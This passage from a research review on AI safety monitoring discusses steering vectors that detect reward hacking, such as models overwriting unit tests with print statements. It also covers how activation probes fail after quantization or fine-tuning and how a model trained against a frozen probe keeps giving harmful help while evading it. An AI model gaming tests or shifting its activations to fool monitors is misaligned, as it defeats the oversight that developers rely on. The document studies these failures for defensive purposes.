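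However, the gap between the placebo and the random direction is weak evidence for this explanation. The random direction lay outside the subspace the adapter operates in, while the other two lay inside it. Each evaluation also used only 32 prompts, so a rate of 0.094 would be three hacks, and a difference between zero and three could easily be due to chance.

### Scoring the vectors without the shortcut

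The author then trained the model without the added hacks and saved the first checkpoint that had produced both a hack and a correct solution. The new test measured how well each direction could sort held-out solutions, using the F-beta score with β = 0.5:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,PR}{0.25\,P+R}$$

Here *P* is precision and *R* is recall. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and gives precision more weight than F1 does. This suits gradient routing if the author is right about false positives. One real vector came from pairs of solutions that the author wrote, and the other from pairs that the model wrote.

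| Place in the model | Vampire placebo | Author's pairs | Model's pairs | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Weight gradients | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Inside the adapter | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Adapter output | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

None of the real vectors reached 0.5. At a recall of 50%, a score of 0.37 corresponds to a precision of about 35%, so the vector would quarantine nearly two clean solutions for every hack. In the weight gradients, the placebo even scored higher than the vector from the author's pairs. An unlucky choice of examples probably doesn't explain the low scores, because the author tried many kinds of pairs and reported the best.

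The F-beta score also depends on how common hacks are. Flagging every solution would give a score of 0.26 if 22% were hacks and 0.37 if 32% were. The placebo is therefore a more useful baseline than zero. In the residual stream, the real vectors score only 0.07 and 0.11 higher than the placebo.

The last column shows results for the same formula using correctly labelled solutions from training. The residual stream value of 0.69 corresponds to a precision of about 76% at the same 50% recall, so the quarantine would contain roughly one clean solution for every three hacks. Better examples would therefore help a great deal, but sorting with this kind of direction would still produce many mistakes.

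Another single direction might still exceed 0.69. The formula is a t-statistic, a difference in means divided by its uncertainty, and a trained probe might do better, as Sadeghi and Becker found for truthfulness. At the adapter output, using the model's pairs gave 0.45, while using the true labels gave 0.30. Unless that difference is noise, the formula does not find the best direction even when every label is correct.

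The author also tried using the vector only to set the starting weights of two adapters, so that one would tend to learn hacks and the other clean solutions. Removing the first adapter after training cut the hack rate from 0.529 to 0.195. But when the author reversed the vector's sign, the final model's hack rate was 0.22. On 32 prompts, 0.195 and 0.22 differ by about one hack, so it's unclear how much of the improvement depended on what the vector represented.

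All these results come from one author, one small model and few runs. The test also scored whole solutions, so it can't show whether the vector picks out the tokens that define the false run_tests() function.

### A "shortcut" direction that worked better

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied nearly the same loophole in Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B and got much better results. They used 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to code to compute a direction for taking shortcuts. In one pair, an employee is judged by how many support tickets they close, and either closes tickets without fixing anything or fixes the underlying problem.

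The shortcut direction separated hacks from other solutions with an AUC of 0.97, while placebo directions for verbosity, formality and code style had AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.57. When Wu and Tang recomputed the shortcut direction after reinforcement learning, its cosine similarity with the original was at least 0.99, so training on the loophole had barely changed it.

They used the direction to change the rewards. The model writes 16 solutions to each problem, and *z* measures how far a solution's shortcut score is above the group's average, in standard deviations. In the more successful version, a solution with a positive *z* has its reward *r* changed to

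$$r' = r\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{1+e^{-z}}\right)$$

Wu and Tang set α to 2, so the penalty can exceed the reward. A solution whose score is just above average loses its entire reward, and one whose score is a standard deviation above average gets −0.46*r*. They describe reading the score at the prompt's last token, but all 16 solutions share the same prompt and would get the same score there, so the score presumably comes from a later token.

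The method cut the hack rate from 99.9% to 24.9% on Phi and from 78.9% to 15.1% on Llama. Asking another language model to identify hacks worked nearly as well, cutting the rates to 31.6% and 23.6%. On Qwen3-4B, the model used in the vampire experiment, the shortcut penalty cut hacking from 79.0% to 18.1%. A peculiarity of Qwen3-4B is therefore unlikely to explain the poor results in the vampire experiment, although Wu and Tang don't report an AUC for that model.

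The control runs also provide some evidence on whether sorting needs high precision. When the model could not alter the tests, nearly every penalised solution was honest, yet the penalty barely changed accuracy on the programming problems. Phi scored 15.0% with the penalty and 15.2% without it, and Llama scored 6.8% in both cases. The penalties may have fallen roughly at random on honest solutions and so largely cancelled out. Sorting errors might do more harm with gradient routing, because it deletes what the model learned from a misclassified sample.

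### A direction from the model's own reasoning

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, computed a direction from a larger model's own behaviour, using transcripts of Qwen3.5-27B working on programming tasks with corrupted tests that an honest solution could not pass. Another language model labelled each sentence-length segment as hacking, declining to hack, or neither. Its hacking labels had an F1 score of 0.784 against those of human annotators.

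For each class, they subtracted the average of a transcript's other segments from the average of the segments in that class, then averaged the differences over the training transcripts that contained that class. For hacking, this was 19 of the 24. This gave a hacking vector $v_h$ and a declining vector $v_d$. After scaling both to length one, they took the difference:

$$u = \frac{\hat v_h-\hat v_d}{\lVert \hat v_h-\hat v_d\rVert}$$

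The second subtraction matters because $v_h$ and $v_d$ had a cosine of 0.35. Both kinds of segment tend to come at the end of a stretch of reasoning, just before the model acts, so a gate using $v_h$ alone could fire whenever the model was about to act. After the subtraction, *u* still had a cosine of −0.24 with a direction for being close to the next action, so approaching any action still tends to lower the score somewhat.

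The highest projection onto *u* in the recent reasoning gave better early warning of a hacking edit than the average did. Meek and colleagues therefore tried activation capping, the method Lu and colleagues used on the Assistant Axis, which pushes a token's projection down only when it exceeds a limit. A cap at −8 cut the hack rate from 27% to 3%, while the share of ordinary problems solved rose from 75% to 77%. But pushing every token down by 6 units cut hacking to 0% with the same 77% solve rate, so the cap's good results are not evidence that it acts on the right tokens.

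Meek and colleagues next tried *u* on everyday writing and question-answering tasks that also invite reward hacking. The activations had a different distribution, so they set aside 91 of the 400 prompts to choose new settings. On the other 309, steering 24 units away from hacking cut the hack rate from 42% to 28%, whereas on code, steering 2 units had cut it from 27% to 3%. The direction still had an effect in the new domain, but the strength used on code would not have carried over. They tested only steering there, so it is unknown whether *u* can detect hacks in ordinary prose.

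The direction is also not specific to reward hacking. In a test modelled on one by Bergen and colleagues (2026), the model wrote short stories in which a character had to answer an awkward question. Characters lied in 33% of the stories without steering, 56% with the strongest steering towards hacking, and 27% with the strongest steering away from it. A gate based on *u* might therefore fire on a story about a liar, though nobody has tested this.

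Reward hacking may also be too broad a category for one detector. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) tested detectors on types of hacking they were not trained on. Detectors transferred fairly well between flattering the user and padding answers, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.77. When either the training or the test data involved cheating on code, the AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62.

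### Why the results differ

The choice of metric explains little of the gap between Wu and Tang's result and the vampire experiment. If the scores of hacks and other solutions follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.97 with a well-chosen threshold gives an F-beta of about 0.6 even when only 1 solution in 100 is a hack. F-beta would fall to 0.37 only if about 1 solution in 1,000 were a hack.

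Labelled examples from the model's own behaviour probably help, since using true labels raised the residual-stream score from 0.37 to 0.69. But Wu and Tang used no labelled solutions, so a lack of labels can't be the whole explanation.

The stage of training seems a more promising explanation. In Wu and Tang's runs, early attempts to hack often failed because the model wrote replacement tests that its own solution could not pass. After about 25 steps, it learned to replace the tests with simple print statements, and these soon became the most common hacks, so much of their sample consists of late hacks that closely resemble one another. The vampire experiment used a checkpoint that had only just begun to hack, and the behaviour may have been less distinct in the activations at that stage.

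The late hacks' shared wording could account for part of the high AUC. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* found that probes for three other behaviours, including sycophancy, lost 8 to 38 points of AUC when text that gave the behaviour away was removed. Wu and Tang's controls don't rule this out, because placebos for verbosity and code style would not necessarily respond to a particular phrase.

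A direct comparison would apply both vectors and several placebo directions to the same solutions, saved early and late in training. The early solutions matter most for gradient routing, which has to send hacks to the quarantine before the rest of the model learns them and so can't rely on a direction that detects hacks only once they are common.

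## Safety monitors after quantization and fine-tuning

The shortcut direction in Wu and Tang's experiments barely changed during reinforcement learning, but that result covers only one direction and one kind of training. Developers also compress models to save memory and fine-tune them for new tasks, often while keeping the same monitor. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested how well frozen probes work after these changes.

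Duan trained linear probes as four monitors on two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. The harmfulness monitor detects harmful requests, the privacy monitor personal details such as names and numbers, and the high-stakes monitor situations with serious consequences. The refusal monitor uses XSTest to separate unsafe requests from safe ones that look similar. Despite its name, it classifies the request rather than the model's decision to refuse.

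Each probe reads the last token of the prompt at one of six layers. Duan trained five probes for every layer, each on a different sample of the training data. After an update, Duan ran the same test prompts through the new model and scored them with the old probes.

Quantization stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, usually 8 or 4 instead of 16. LoRA fine-tunes a model by leaving its weights fixed and training an adapter that adds a small correction to them. QLoRA does the same with a quantized model.

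The study covers twelve updates: five quantization methods, three LoRA adapters (for general instructions, safety and privacy), the same three adapters merged permanently into the weights, and a QLoRA safety adapter. Two models, four monitors, twelve updates, six layers and five probes make 2,880 combinations, which Duan calls cells. Three quantization methods were available only for Qwen, which left 2,520 completed cells.

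Before the full run, Duan defined a big drop as a fall in AUC of 0.05 or more, and an operational failure as an AUC below 0.70 after the update.

### Quantization compared with fine-tuning

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit and 4-bit quantization, both models | 480 | −0.002 | 1.46% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantization, Qwen | 240 | −0.006 | 3.33% | 0% |
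| Quantization of weights and activations, Qwen | 120 | −0.006 | 0.83% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.33% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.19% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The gap between quantization and fine-tuning does not depend on the exact cut-off for a big drop. At every cut-off Duan tried between 0.03 and 0.07, big drops occurred in fewer than 7% of cases with quantization and more than 35% with every kind of LoRA. Duan's explanation is that quantization methods are designed to preserve what the model does, while fine-tuning has no such constraint.

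However, the number of cells overstates the evidence, because all 720 LoRA cells come from six adapters, three for each model. The merged cells use the same six adapters, so their nearly identical results mainly confirm that merging does no further harm.

It's also unclear whether QLoRA damages probes more than LoRA does. The LoRA row averages safety, privacy and general adapters, while the QLoRA row contains only safety adapters. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) has a fairer comparison, with both kinds of adapter trained to refuse harmful requests. It used Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, with 256 or 512 training examples. QLoRA damaged XSTest probes more than LoRA did in two of the four comparisons and less in the other two.

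Bakker and Louizos also found that quantization generally did less damage than fine-tuning. On Qwen 7B, quantization changed the average AUC by less than 0.005, while the adapters lowered it by 0.048 to 0.081. Quantization did more damage on the smaller model, where the 4-bit version lost 0.036, mostly at one layer.

A direction can move under quantization without much effect on detection. In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) recomputed the refusal direction in simulated quantized copies of Qwen2.5 1.5B. Its cosine with the original direction was 0.9999 at 8 bits and 0.965 (about 15 degrees) at 4 bits. In the 4-bit model, sampling noise alone would produce an angle of about 11 degrees between directions computed from separate halves of the prompts, so the 4-bit direction had probably rotated. The test detected no movement at 8 bits.

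A monitor that still works after quantization doesn't show that the model is still safe. Varshney cites work by Kadadekar in which 4-bit quantization cut refusals by 12 to 68 percentage points while preserving output quality. A probe could still detect harmful requests in a model that had become more likely to answer them.

### Which monitors failed

The four monitors differed greatly. The medians in this table cover all updates, including quantization.

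| Monitor | Big drops | Operational failures | Median AUC before update | Median change in AUC | Median change in recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 57.1% | 28.4% | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points |
| Harmfulness | 35.9% | 4.3% | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes | 21.0% | 4.0% | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points |
| Refusal | 7.9% | 0% | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points |

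These averages understate the risk from fine-tuning because a third of the cells involve only quantization, which caused 16 of the 768 big drops. Even if all 16 were in the privacy monitor, fine-tuning caused big drops in at least 344 of that monitor's 420 fine-tuning cells, or 82%. Fine-tuning also caused all of the monitor's operational failures, which occurred in 43% of those cells.

Part of the reason may be that some of the adapters retrained how the model handles personal information. The privacy probes also started with the lowest AUC, so a smaller drop would bring them to 0.70. Duan suggests that the presence of a specific personal detail may be a finer distinction than harmfulness and easier for training to displace.

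The refusal monitor's stability is less certain. Bakker and Louizos tested probes for the same distinction at the same six layers of the same Qwen 7B model, and found average losses about ten times Duan's median. A few very large losses raise an average more than a median, and the two studies also used different fine-tuning data. Neither study shows how much of the gap each difference explains.

A small drop in AUC can hide a larger loss of recall in practice. The high-stakes monitor's AUC fell by only 0.014, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it missed 11.7 more of every 100 true cases. AUC is the average recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, so a probe could lose all its recall at rates below 1% and its AUC would fall by at most 0.01. A developer who can tolerate few false alarms uses only that part of the curve.

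The recall figures are noisy because a balanced test set has only about 150 negative examples, so a 1% false-positive rate allows only one false alarm. They also overstate the recall of a deployed monitor, because they use a new threshold chosen to give that rate on the updated model. A deployed monitor would still use the old threshold.

Duan also trained predictors to rank cells by how much their AUC would fall, using only information available before testing the updated model. For unseen types of update, the predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average of past results. A developer with hundreds of probes could use such a ranking to decide which to check first, but would still have to check them.

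It is uncertain how far these results extend to large deployed models. The two models tested have 2 and 7 billion parameters. All the LoRA adapters had rank 16, which limits how complex the change to each weight matrix can be, so full fine-tuning could move activations in more ways. The high-stakes examples are synthetic and built from matched templates, but the contrast between quantization and fine-tuning is slightly larger without them.

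Which token the probe reads may matter more. Nearly all the results come from probes that read the last token of the prompt. In a small check on 12 cells, probes that read the model's response lost 0.082 AUC, compared with 0.030 for those that read the prompt. Monitors that read a model's output could therefore be more fragile than the main results suggest.

### The signal moved

Duan retrained the probes in 42 cells to test whether the updated models had lost a distinction or only encoded it in a different direction. The new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC. At that rate, a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85 would return to about 0.948. So in most of these cells the concept could still be read from the activations, but the old direction no longer marked it well.

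Retraining needs labelled examples, which can be expensive to collect. If the signal has only moved, a developer may be able to find it again without labels by learning how the activations changed. Duan's method, called realignment, works as follows:

1. Choose a set of prompts that are not in the monitor's test set. Nobody needs to label them.
2. Run each prompt through the old and new models and record its activation at the monitor's layer. This gives pairs $(h_i, h'_i)$, where $h_i$ comes from the old model and $h'_i$ from the new one.
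3. Fit a matrix *A* that turns each new activation into an approximation of the old one, $Ah'_i \approx h_i$.
4. When a new prompt arrives, compute its activation $h'$ in the new model, convert it to $Ah'$, and apply the old probe.

A made-up example in two dimensions shows why this can work. Suppose the old model gives harmful prompts the activation (2, 1) and harmless ones (0, 1), and the probe reads the first number. An update swaps the two numbers, so harmful prompts are now at (1, 2) and harmless ones at (1, 0). The old probe scores both at 1 and can't separate them. But the unlabelled pairs reveal the swap, and a matrix that reverses it restores the scores of 2 and 0.

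The last step is equivalent to replacing the probe vector *w* with $A^{\top}w$, the same conversion that Sadeghi and Becker used to transfer probes between unrelated models. Realignment therefore replaces the fixed direction with a new one, computed from the old direction and the observed change in activations. The same matrix works for every monitor at a given layer, so a developer with many probes needs little extra computation for each one.

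Realignment repaired 111 of the 216 cells Duan tested, and the other 105 had not degraded enough to need repair. As a check, Duan tried random matrices and matrices fitted to wrongly matched pairs, and both made detection much worse.

A probe counted as repaired if it recovered half its lost AUC or its AUC rose above 0.70. The actual recoveries were much better than this lenient standard required. The privacy monitor's AUC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates, and the harmfulness monitor's returned to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951.

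Bakker and Louizos tried to make probes less dependent on the model's coordinates. They described each prompt by the angles between its activation and those of several hundred reference prompts, called anchors, and trained the probe on these angles. When they combined the activations from all six layers before measuring the angles, the probes lost at most 1.2 points of AUC on Qwen 7B after fine-tuning. When they used the angles from one layer at a time, the probes lost 6.5 to 13.0 points, more than ordinary probes lost in all four comparisons. Much of the benefit may therefore come from combining layers, and a comparison with an ordinary probe on the same six layers would help test this.

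### Resetting the threshold

All these repairs are meant to restore the AUC rather than the gate's decisions. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained harmful-request probes on one public model, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and applied the probes and thresholds unchanged to an updated version of the model.

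By Duan's criteria, none of the probes had degraded in any of the 18 combinations of update and dataset. But the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten combinations and fell by more than half in another. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12% while the AUC fell by only 0.006.

Missed cases are harder to notice than false alarms because they don't prompt complaints. When the 7-billion-parameter Mistral chat model was updated from version 0.1 to 0.2, the frozen gate's recall fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, even though its AUC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973.

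Shire and Kim also trained their own rank-16 LoRA adapters on Mistral 7B. After 25 steps on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, the monitor's false-positive rate was typically off its 1% target by a factor of about 10 across layers. After 25 steps on Alpaca's everyday instructions, it was typically off by a factor of about 1.6. The errors were no larger after 400 steps than after 25, so a developer can't assume that a brief fine-tune will leave the monitor accurate.

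The mean and standard deviation of the benign scores explain most of these changes. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the false-positive rate at threshold *T* is

$$\text{FPR} = 1-\Phi\left(\frac{T-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. A threshold that flags 1% lies 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.33 above the new mean and the gate flags about 9% of benign prompts, with no change in AUC.

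Varshney simulated two ways a probe can degrade. When every score shifted by a large amount, choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy. When the signal became weaker relative to the noise, a new threshold recovered only 17% to 37%, and the probe itself needed repair.

Shire and Kim usually needed only to choose a new threshold for their probes. They ran 1,000 stored benign prompts through the updated model and chose the threshold that flagged 1% of them. In nine cases tested, this brought the average false-positive rate on other benign prompts to between 0.98% and 1.02%. Recall fell slightly for one update but stayed close to its old level or rose for the others. The method needs no new labels, but the stored prompts must resemble the traffic to be monitored.

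Realignment was less reliable for this purpose. Duan does not specify how to fit the matrix, so Shire and Kim tried two methods. Ridge regression, which minimises the squared error but discourages large entries in the matrix, left the false-positive rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases. A matrix restricted to rotations and reflections missed by that much in 13 of the 27. One likely reason is that regression tends to predict values closer to the average than the true ones, which changes how many scores reach the threshold. Developers should therefore choose a probe's threshold again after realigning it.

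The probe's confidence is a poor warning of these problems. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* simulated small random changes to the inputs of a safety classifier and found that its AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, no better than guessing, while its average confidence fell by only 14%. A developer who watched only confidence could have missed the failure, though simulated noise may not resemble a real update.

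### Training against the probe

The updates discussed so far changed the probe's readings as a side effect. A developer can also train a model directly to lower a probe's score, hoping to remove the behaviour too. But the model may learn to avoid detection instead, so some researchers argue that developers should never train on such signals.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this on two models that comply with many harmful requests: Mistral 7B, and a version of Llama 3 8B from which the researchers had removed the tendency to refuse. At each step, the model writes replies to harmful and benign prompts, and a probe gives every token a score *z*, where a positive score means harmful. Training then adjusts a LoRA adapter to reduce the average of

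$$\max(0,\,1+z)$$

The penalty reaches zero when every token scores −1 or lower. The model can achieve this by writing harmless text, or by shifting its activations while still writing harmful text. A second penalty discourages changes to the model's answers on ordinary requests.

The researchers compared three ways of handling the probe after each change to the model: leaving it alone (frozen), training it a little further (continuously updated), and training a new one from scratch (retrained). The last two used the same labelled texts as the original probe, with activations from the current model.

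| Regime | Harmful behaviour | Probe used in training | AUC of a fresh probe afterwards: Mistral | AUC of a fresh probe afterwards: Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | high | | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | remained high | stopped flagging harmful replies | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Continuously updated | fell substantially | rotated by up to about 90 degrees | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Retrained | fell substantially | rotated by up to about 90 degrees | 0.88 | 0.90 |

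In the frozen regime, the penalty fell to zero while the model kept giving harmful help. The scores of harmful and benign replies both fell until the harmful ones crossed the probe's boundary. The two groups remained separable, so the concept was still readable, but the old threshold no longer worked. Because both sets of scores had fallen, a new threshold set on benign replies might have restored some detection. The study does not report the old probe's AUC, so it's unclear how much.

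Refitting the probe made this evasion harder because the probe moved with the activations, and the models became less harmful. But they almost never learned to refuse. They often reinterpreted the request, such as by answering a question about making a bomb with a recipe for a "bomb dish", and many replies, especially Mistral's, were incoherent. The results were better for honesty. Training Qwen3 14B against a continuously updated linear probe raised its score on an honesty test from 0.47 to 0.63, and its replies remained coherent.

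A fresh linear probe could still detect harmfulness after training in all three regimes, with an AUC within 0.01 of its original value. The researchers tested honesty with continuously updated probes, and the AUC fell only from 0.99 to 0.98. These figures come from the best layer in each model. In the retrained regime, some later layers became harder to probe.

This is good evidence that the training did not erase the concepts. It's weaker evidence that a monitor would catch the trained model's own bad behaviour, because the harmfulness probes were tested on replies from an existing dataset. The trained model might represent harmful text differently when writing it than when reading it. Testing fresh probes on harmful replies written by the trained model would address this.

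Fitting a fresh probe also requires labels and access to the new model's activations. If a developer trains against an updated probe but keeps an older copy as an independent monitor, the older copy will not have been refitted to the new activations. The concept's direction may have rotated by up to 90 degrees, so the developer should test the older copy on labelled replies before relying on it.

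## Harmful-request probes carried from a base model to its successors

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that probes for harmful requests lost almost no AUC when carried from a base model to the chat and reasoning models trained from it. This is surprising because LoRA, which changes a model fairly little and takes far less training, damaged many of the probes in Duan's study.

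The study covers four base models: Qwen2.5-Math 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B. Each has two successors, the developer's own chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples prepared with a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. An auditor who could use one probe on a base model and both its successors would not have to collect labels and retrain the probe for every release.

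### XSTest's matched prompts

Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 450 short questions also used for Duan's refusal monitor. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) introduced the set in *XSTest* to find chat models that refuse harmless questions because of an alarming word. For example, when asked where to buy a can of coke, Llama 2 70B with its original system prompt replied that it could not help anyone obtain illegal drugs. It fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 22%.

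The 250 safe questions come in ten types of 25. Some use a word with a second, harmless meaning ("kill a Python process") or a figure of speech ("killing time"). Others have a harmless target, such as gutting a fish, or a harmless setting, such as building a weapon in Minecraft. The remaining types are definitions ("What is LSD?"), historical events, two types of nonsensical questions about discrimination ("Why should white grapes not have kids?"), and two about the privacy of public figures and fictional characters.

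Röttger and colleagues then made small edits to the safe questions to produce 200 unsafe ones, changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person", for example. The two discrimination types share one set of 25 unsafe questions, as do the two privacy types. Alarming words appear in both the safe and unsafe questions, so a classifier can't easily do well just by spotting them.

Tsatsos sorted the questions into eight groups, keeping each safe type with its unsafe counterparts. He trained a probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth, repeating this with each group as the test group. Memorising that one particular use of "kill" is harmless therefore doesn't improve a probe's score.

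### Measuring the rotation

Each probe uses the average activation over the last eight tokens of the question. Tsatsos gave the models raw text without a chat template, so that all three models in a family processed the same tokens. He chose the layer using only the training groups, then applied the base model's probe unchanged to the same layer of each successor.

To measure rotation, he computed the difference in means between unsafe and safe questions in each model and took the angle between the two directions. A few coordinates of the residual stream have very large values and can dominate a cosine, so he divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model before comparing directions. Without this scaling, the cosine between the base and distilled directions in the Qwen2.5-Math family ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which group he left out.

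| Base model | Successor | Rotation | AUC of base probe on base model | AUC of base probe on successor | AUC of successor's own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Chat | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
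| Qwen2.5 14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Chat | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Chat | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The directions rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUC. The two smallest rotations were almost equal, but one came with a gain of 0.027 and the other with 0.006. Tsatsos repeated the test on prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark by other researchers that the probes weren't trained on, and the AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

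The last column shows that a reused probe still performs worse than a retrained one. The two classes were easier to separate in every successor than in its base model, and the old probe captured only part of that improvement. On the distilled Llama, it ranked 10.3% of pairs wrongly, compared with 7.0% for a retrained probe.

Small losses are also hard to rule out with only eight groups. For the distilled Qwen2.5-Math, the confidence interval includes a loss of 0.045, close to what Duan counted as a big drop. Tsatsos warns that his XSTest intervals are too narrow, because any two training sets share most of their questions. An average can also hide a failure on one topic. When Tsatsos used the same layer for every group, the Llama probe lost 0.125 on historical events after distillation. Agreement across four model families and two test sets is therefore better evidence than any single row.

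### How much a rotation should cost

A simple model predicts how much damage a rotation should do. Suppose the successor's safe and unsafe activations form two round clouds with standard deviation σ in every direction, and their centres are a distance *D* apart. A probe pointing straight from one centre to the other separates the scores by *D*/σ standard deviations. An old probe at an angle θ to that line sees a gap of only *D* cos θ. The spread of its scores is still σ, because the clouds are equally wide in all directions. So

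$$\frac{d'_{\text{old}}}{d'_{\text{own}}}=\frac{D\cos\theta/\sigma}{D/\sigma}=\cos\theta, \qquad \text{AUC}=\Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here *d′* is the separation in standard deviations. The √2 appears because AUC compares two random scores, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of σ√2.

Cosines fall slowly at small angles, so moderate rotations weaken a probe only a little. If a successor's own probe has an AUC of 0.93, its *d′* is about 2.09. A 30-degree rotation leaves 87% of that, for an AUC of 0.90. At 60 degrees the AUC would be 0.77, and at 81 degrees, the angle between the base and assistant refusal directions in OLMo-3, it would be 0.59. Rotations as large as those Tsatsos found should therefore reduce the AUC only slightly, but his results aren't evidence that much larger ones would be harmless.

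For the distilled models, cos θ is between 0.82 and 0.86. The old probes kept 0.88 to 0.98 of the separation that the successors' own probes achieved. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation lies in directions perpendicular to the probe, where movement can't change its score. This would explain why the AUC didn't fall, but not why the old probes kept a larger fraction of the separation than cos θ.

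Suppose the two classes differ by (2, 0) in the base model and by (2, 1.15) in the successor, a rotation of 30 degrees. The gap along the first dimension is still 2, so the AUC of a probe along that dimension doesn't change. If the standard deviation is 1 in both dimensions, a new probe that also uses the second dimension can reach a separation of 2.31. The old probe's separation is 87% of that, which is the cosine of the rotation angle. If the second dimension instead has a standard deviation of 2, a new probe can reach only 2.08, and the old probe's separation is 96% of that.

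The old probes may have done better than predicted because the directions rotated towards noisier dimensions that were of little use for detection. Alternatively, the successors' own probes, trained on only about 400 questions each, may not have used all the new information, which would make the old probes look better by comparison. The excess is also uncertain, since within a single family it is distinguishable from zero only for Qwen2.5-Math. Among the four chat models, two old probes kept more than cos θ and two kept less.

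### Directions unrelated to safety

To test whether the 35-degree rotation meant that training had specifically changed how the model represents harm, Tsatsos measured the rotation of 38 control directions after distillation. For 35 of them, he divided the eight groups of questions into two sets of four in every possible way and took the difference in means. The other three marked whether a question began with "How", contained a capitalised word after the first, or was longer than the median.

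The controls rotated by similar amounts. The safety direction rotated slightly more than all 35 group divisions in three families and slightly less in the fourth, by margins of about 0.01 in cosine. The direction for length rotated more than the safety direction in every family. Distillation evidently moved the activations in general, so the angle is not evidence that it changed how the model treats harmful requests.

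### Apparent harm and actual harm

A keyword filter would transfer perfectly to every successor because it doesn't use the model's activations. Good transfer therefore doesn't show whether a probe detects harm or just the words that usually accompany it.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that many probes behave much like keyword filters. They trained probes to separate harmful prompts from everyday ones in seven chat models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but on HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests, they recognised at most 31% and sometimes none. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate on the original datasets, so the probes' high accuracy there was weak evidence that they had learned anything beyond wording.

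Wang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to remove the harm from each prompt but keep its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes labelled 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless prompts, the probes labelled 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The researchers conclude that the probes relied on typical phrasing. They also found that the probes relied on trigger words, labelling 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe questions as harmful.

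The rewording result is weaker than it looks, because probes of this kind also called most unfamiliar harmful requests harmless, so they may simply label anything unfamiliar as harmless. The other results alone show that the probes were unreliable. Three of the models could themselves distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, answering correctly at least 96.5% of the time when Wang and colleagues asked them directly.

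Chat training made little difference to these failures. On an unseen set of harmful requests, probe accuracy was 33% to 47% with base models and 34% to 43% with their chat versions. A probe could therefore be about equally accurate on a base model and its chat version but still detect harmful requests poorly.

Training on XSTest should reduce this problem because alarming words don't reveal which of its requests are harmful. Tsatsos trained text-only classifiers on the same groups of questions as the probes. The best one, which used sequences of three to five characters, had an AUC of 0.728. The base models' probes beat it on every held-out group in every family, with average margins of 0.15 to 0.20. On XSTest, then, the probes detected something beyond the wording.

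The margin shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20 on the OR-Bench prompts, which consist of 655 toxic requests and 1,319 benign ones that sound harmful. Tsatsos added 500 everyday instructions from Alpaca. The table shows how many prompts each probe flagged on its own base model at its default threshold, a 50% probability of harm.

| Base model | Toxic requests flagged | Alarming but harmless requests flagged | Everyday instructions flagged |
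|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 67% | 29% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 35% | 1% |
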